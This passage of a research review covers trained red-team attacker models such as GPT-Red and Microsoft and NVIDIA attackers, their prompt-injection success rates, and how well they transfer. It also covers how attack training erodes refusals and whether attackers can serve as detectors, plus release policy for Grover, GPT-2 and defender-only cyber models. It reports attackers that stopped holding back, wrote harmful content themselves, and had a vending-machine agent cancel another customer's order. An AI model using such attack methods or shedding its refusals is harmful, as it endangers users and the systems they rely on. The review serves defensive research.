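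OpenAI's figures for GPT-Red are harder to interpret. Wallace and colleagues reran a public prompt-injection contest with GPT-5.1 as the target, and GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Attack training explains only part of the gap. GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red started from, roughly matched the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it. It did much better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them, as GPT-Red could. GPT-Red still did better than GPT-5.5, but Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

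### Attacks on new targets and new goals

An attack model is more useful to a criminal if it works on systems it never trained against. Microsoft's strongest attacker succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three such systems. All three are smaller and older than GPT-4.1, and the comparison doesn't include the untrained attacker, so the attacker may have succeeded partly because the targets were easy. Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained against one model often do poorly against newer ones.

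Wallace and colleagues took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on other GPT-5 models. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier versions. GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three of its assigned goals, including cancelling another customer's order.

In OpenAI's experiments, attackers trained alone did well against the defender they had practised on but worse against others. Training the attacker and defender together produced attackers that were more widely effective, and also produced the most robust defenders. The training method that helps defenders most may therefore also produce the most dangerous attackers.

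Skill carried over less well to new goals. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to pursue any goal described in plain language, such as getting a target to write malicious software. The model's average success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the goals used in training, but only from 21% to 29% on new ones. Another version reached 38% on the new goals.

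The true carry-over may be larger than measured, because Padmakumar and colleagues measured success differently for the two sets of goals. They used a language model to judge the familiar goals and fixed programs to check the new ones, and those programs can miss a success in an unexpected form. On some new goals, both the trained and untrained models scored zero because the automatically written instructions no longer matched the original goal.

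### How much refusal training is lost

Training a model to attack may also make it more willing to answer harmful requests itself. The Microsoft study contains some signs of this. Before training, its reasoning model often recognised that the task was adversarial and held back, which helps explain its success rate of 0.5%. The researchers gave no reward for reasoning that held back, and the model stopped doing so after about ten training steps.

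Attackers in the longer conversations also often answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt to make the target answer it. The researchers wanted attacks, so they gave these outputs no reward. This behavior suggests that the attacker models had little resistance to producing harmful content, but the reported attack success rates don't show how much of that was due to training.

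If attack training weakens an open model's refusals, that adds little to the danger, because about 1,500 examples are enough to remove them directly. Panfilov and colleagues removed refusals this way before measuring the attacks, so their study can't show how much refusal training would survive attack training. Padmakumar and colleagues didn't need to remove refusals. Their starting model had ordinary safety training, yet its attacks succeeded on the training goals about a third of the time before any attack training.

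The loss would matter more for a closed model. Anyone with a stolen copy of GPT-Red would have a model built from GPT-5.5 and could train it further. The ordinary tasks in GPT-Red's training may have preserved some of GPT-5.5's refusals, but the published attack results don't show how many remain.

### Whether anyone tested the attackers as detectors

None of these four studies reports asking its attackers to tell attacks from legitimate inputs.

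| Attackers | Trained to attack? | What judged whether attacks succeeded | Tested as detectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Qwen models | Yes | GPT-4.1 in training, a separate classifier in tests | No |
| NVIDIA's Qwen3-8B | Yes | Other language models and fixed programs | No |
| 22 models with refusals removed | No | A separate classifier | Only on the targets' answers |
| GPT-Red | Yes | Programs and scoring rubrics | No |

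The third row comes closest. During an attack, a judge model scores the target's answers, and Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were better at this. But the judge decides whether an answer is harmful, not whether a prompt is an attack. The models also differ in general ability, which could explain the result.

Their next experiment suggests that attacking and judging are fairly separate skills. They kept the attacker the same and changed the judge. A better judge picked the most promising prompt from a set more reliably, but the share of requests that succeeded within 25 attempts hardly changed. An attacker that can make many attempts doesn't need to be good at recognising which ones will work.

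These studies found more capacity for misuse. They found no better detection, but partly because they didn't measure it, so the attackers might have become better detectors. The studies of hidden-impostor games and network intrusions described earlier measured both attack and detection, but their models had no attack training.

Attack training could make detection worse. A detector needs to recognise when a prompt has a hostile purpose, and the Microsoft reward discouraged the reasoning model from acting on that recognition. The model may still recognise attacks and have learned only to continue anyway. Having it label prompts as hostile or benign before and after training would show whether it got worse at recognising attacks.

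The same study offers some indirect evidence about whether a stronger attacker is worth the extra danger. The researchers trained one defender against the 7-billion-parameter attacker and another against the 14-billion one. Disguised WildJailbreak prompts succeeded 31.7% of the time against the first defender and 21.2% against the second, but the second refused 11.2% of innocent prompts, compared with 4.4% for the first. These rates give a d' of about 2.2 for the first defender and 2.0 for the second. On this test, training against the stronger attacker made the defender more cautious but no better at telling harmful prompts from innocent ones.

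### Defence training that strengthens attacks

Training a model to resist attacks can also help attackers. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) studied image classifiers, which name the object in a photograph. An attacker can make a classifier name the wrong object by slightly changing the photograph's pixels. The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training the classifier on altered photographs with the correct labels.

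An attacker needs a model's weights to calculate which pixels to change. If the target's weights are secret, the attacker can use another model as a stand-in and hope that the altered photograph fools the target too. The researchers collected 36 classifier designs, each in a standard and a hardened version. The main test used eight models as stand-ins, 16 as targets, and 2,000 photographs. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on the altered photographs, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

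| Stand-in used to make the attack | Hardened targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Hardened stand-ins produced stronger attacks on both standard and hardened targets, and the difference was largest for hardened targets. Most of the hardened models in the collection classify between 57% and 69% of unaltered photographs correctly, so attacks from standard models did them fairly limited damage, while attacks from other hardened models did severe damage.

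Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features each model learns to use. A standard classifier may recognise an ostrich by the fine texture of its feathers and details of the background. These cues vary from model to model, so an attack on one model's cues may not affect another. Adversarial training makes fragile details unreliable, so the model learns to rely more on features like the bird's head, body and legs. Other models also use those features, and an attack that disrupts them is more likely to fool all the models.

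The evidence for this explanation is mostly illustrative, based on maps of which pixels influenced a few models. The explanation fits another of the researchers' results, that attacks also carried over well between standard models with closely related designs. The main comparison is also imperfectly matched, because the researchers did the adversarial training themselves but downloaded the standard models already trained. The test also allowed pixel changes eight times as large as those in the adversarial training, so the attacks were much stronger than the ones the adversarially trained targets had been trained to resist.

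A separate program used these classifiers' weights to calculate which pixels to change. The classifiers themselves never learned to write attacks, so the danger comes from publishing the weights. Publishing a hardened detector could help attackers defeat other detectors if the effect also holds for deepfake detectors or guard classifiers, which this study did not test. Awad and colleagues released all their models and code so that others could build on the work.

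### The release of Grover and GPT-2, and the withholding of GPT-Red

Zellers and colleagues shared their news generator, Grover, with other researchers and planned to release it publicly. They argued that secrecy would hurt defenders more than propagandists, who could build their own version. They put the cost at about $10,000 for collecting the articles and $25,000 for training the largest model. Without access to Grover, defenders would lack the best detector of its text at the time, which was 92% accurate.

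The cost estimate is the strongest part of this argument, though a free model still attracts people who would never spend $35,000 to train one or who lack the skill to do it. The detection part is weaker, because defenders needed Grover's text and a good classifier, and neither requires giving everyone the generator.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, from the smallest version in February to the largest in November. The best argument for this policy is that nobody can recall a model once it is published. Releasing a weaker version first lets researchers see how people misuse it and prepare detectors. Solaiman and colleagues support this argument with their finding that text from the second-largest GPT-2 was almost as useful for training a detector as text from the largest.

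A staged release gains time only if nobody else publishes a similar model first. While OpenAI was still withholding its largest GPT-2 model, Zellers and colleagues trained a Grover model of the same size.

OpenAI's policy for GPT-Red is stricter. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is not a product and that OpenAI will not release it. The company can still pass on the benefits by using GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Unlike Grover, GPT-Red is also a model few outsiders could copy, because Wallace and colleagues used about as much computing for it as OpenAI's recent main models needed for the same stage of training.

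The main drawback of keeping GPT-Red secret is that it protects only OpenAI's products. Other companies' agents may share some of the weaknesses GPT-Red exploits, but their developers can't use it to check. Secrecy also doesn't prevent people from building weaker attackers, as in the Microsoft and NVIDIA studies, which used small open models.

### Publishing attack samples or a detector instead

For detection, defenders would probably get most of the benefit of an attack generator from samples of its output. Grover needed thousands of labelled articles to detect its own text well, and Zellers and colleagues report that accuracy rose to as much as 98% with more articles.

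A detector trained on a fixed set of samples can fail, however, when the generator's word-sampling method changes, as one of OpenAI's GPT-2 detectors did. Defenders who have the generator can produce whatever examples they are missing. If they have only a published collection, the developer could reduce the problem by generating new samples on request.

Some samples are more dangerous to share than others. A labelled fake news article is of little further use to a propagandist, but anyone can copy a prompt injection that still works. Publishing such attacks is safer after the weakness has been fixed. Wallace and colleagues did something like this by printing attacks that fooled older models next to GPT-5.6's safe responses, although the older models may remain vulnerable. The Microsoft researchers published their training method but no new attack data, and removed sensitive parts from their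 examples. That is a reasonable precaution, but defenders who want training data then have to build an attacker first.

Publishing only a detector would spare defenders the work of training one, but the detector would become outdated as generators changed. Attackers could also use it to test whether their attacks evade it. Pathak and Dufour's image generators learned to fool a frozen classifier with no loss of quality. If a detector is built from the generator's own weights, as Grover's is, someone might be able to retrain it to generate text again. Offering the detector as an online service would keep the weights private and let the developer limit suspicious use.

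Defenders looking for weaknesses need a model that can attack their own system. Samples are a poor substitute, because every system has different weaknesses. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of its main model, after many had complained that ordinary models refused their requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber's successor, announced in November 2026 in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, is trained to find and confirm exploitable weaknesses while staying within limits set by the researcher using it. Defenders apply for access through OpenAI's Daybreak programme.

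With vetted access, OpenAI can let defenders use a model to test their own systems without releasing it to everyone, but the safety of this depends on how well OpenAI screens applicants and monitors what they do. The argument for vetted access is that it helps defenders find and fix weaknesses, so it holds even if attack training does nothing for detection.
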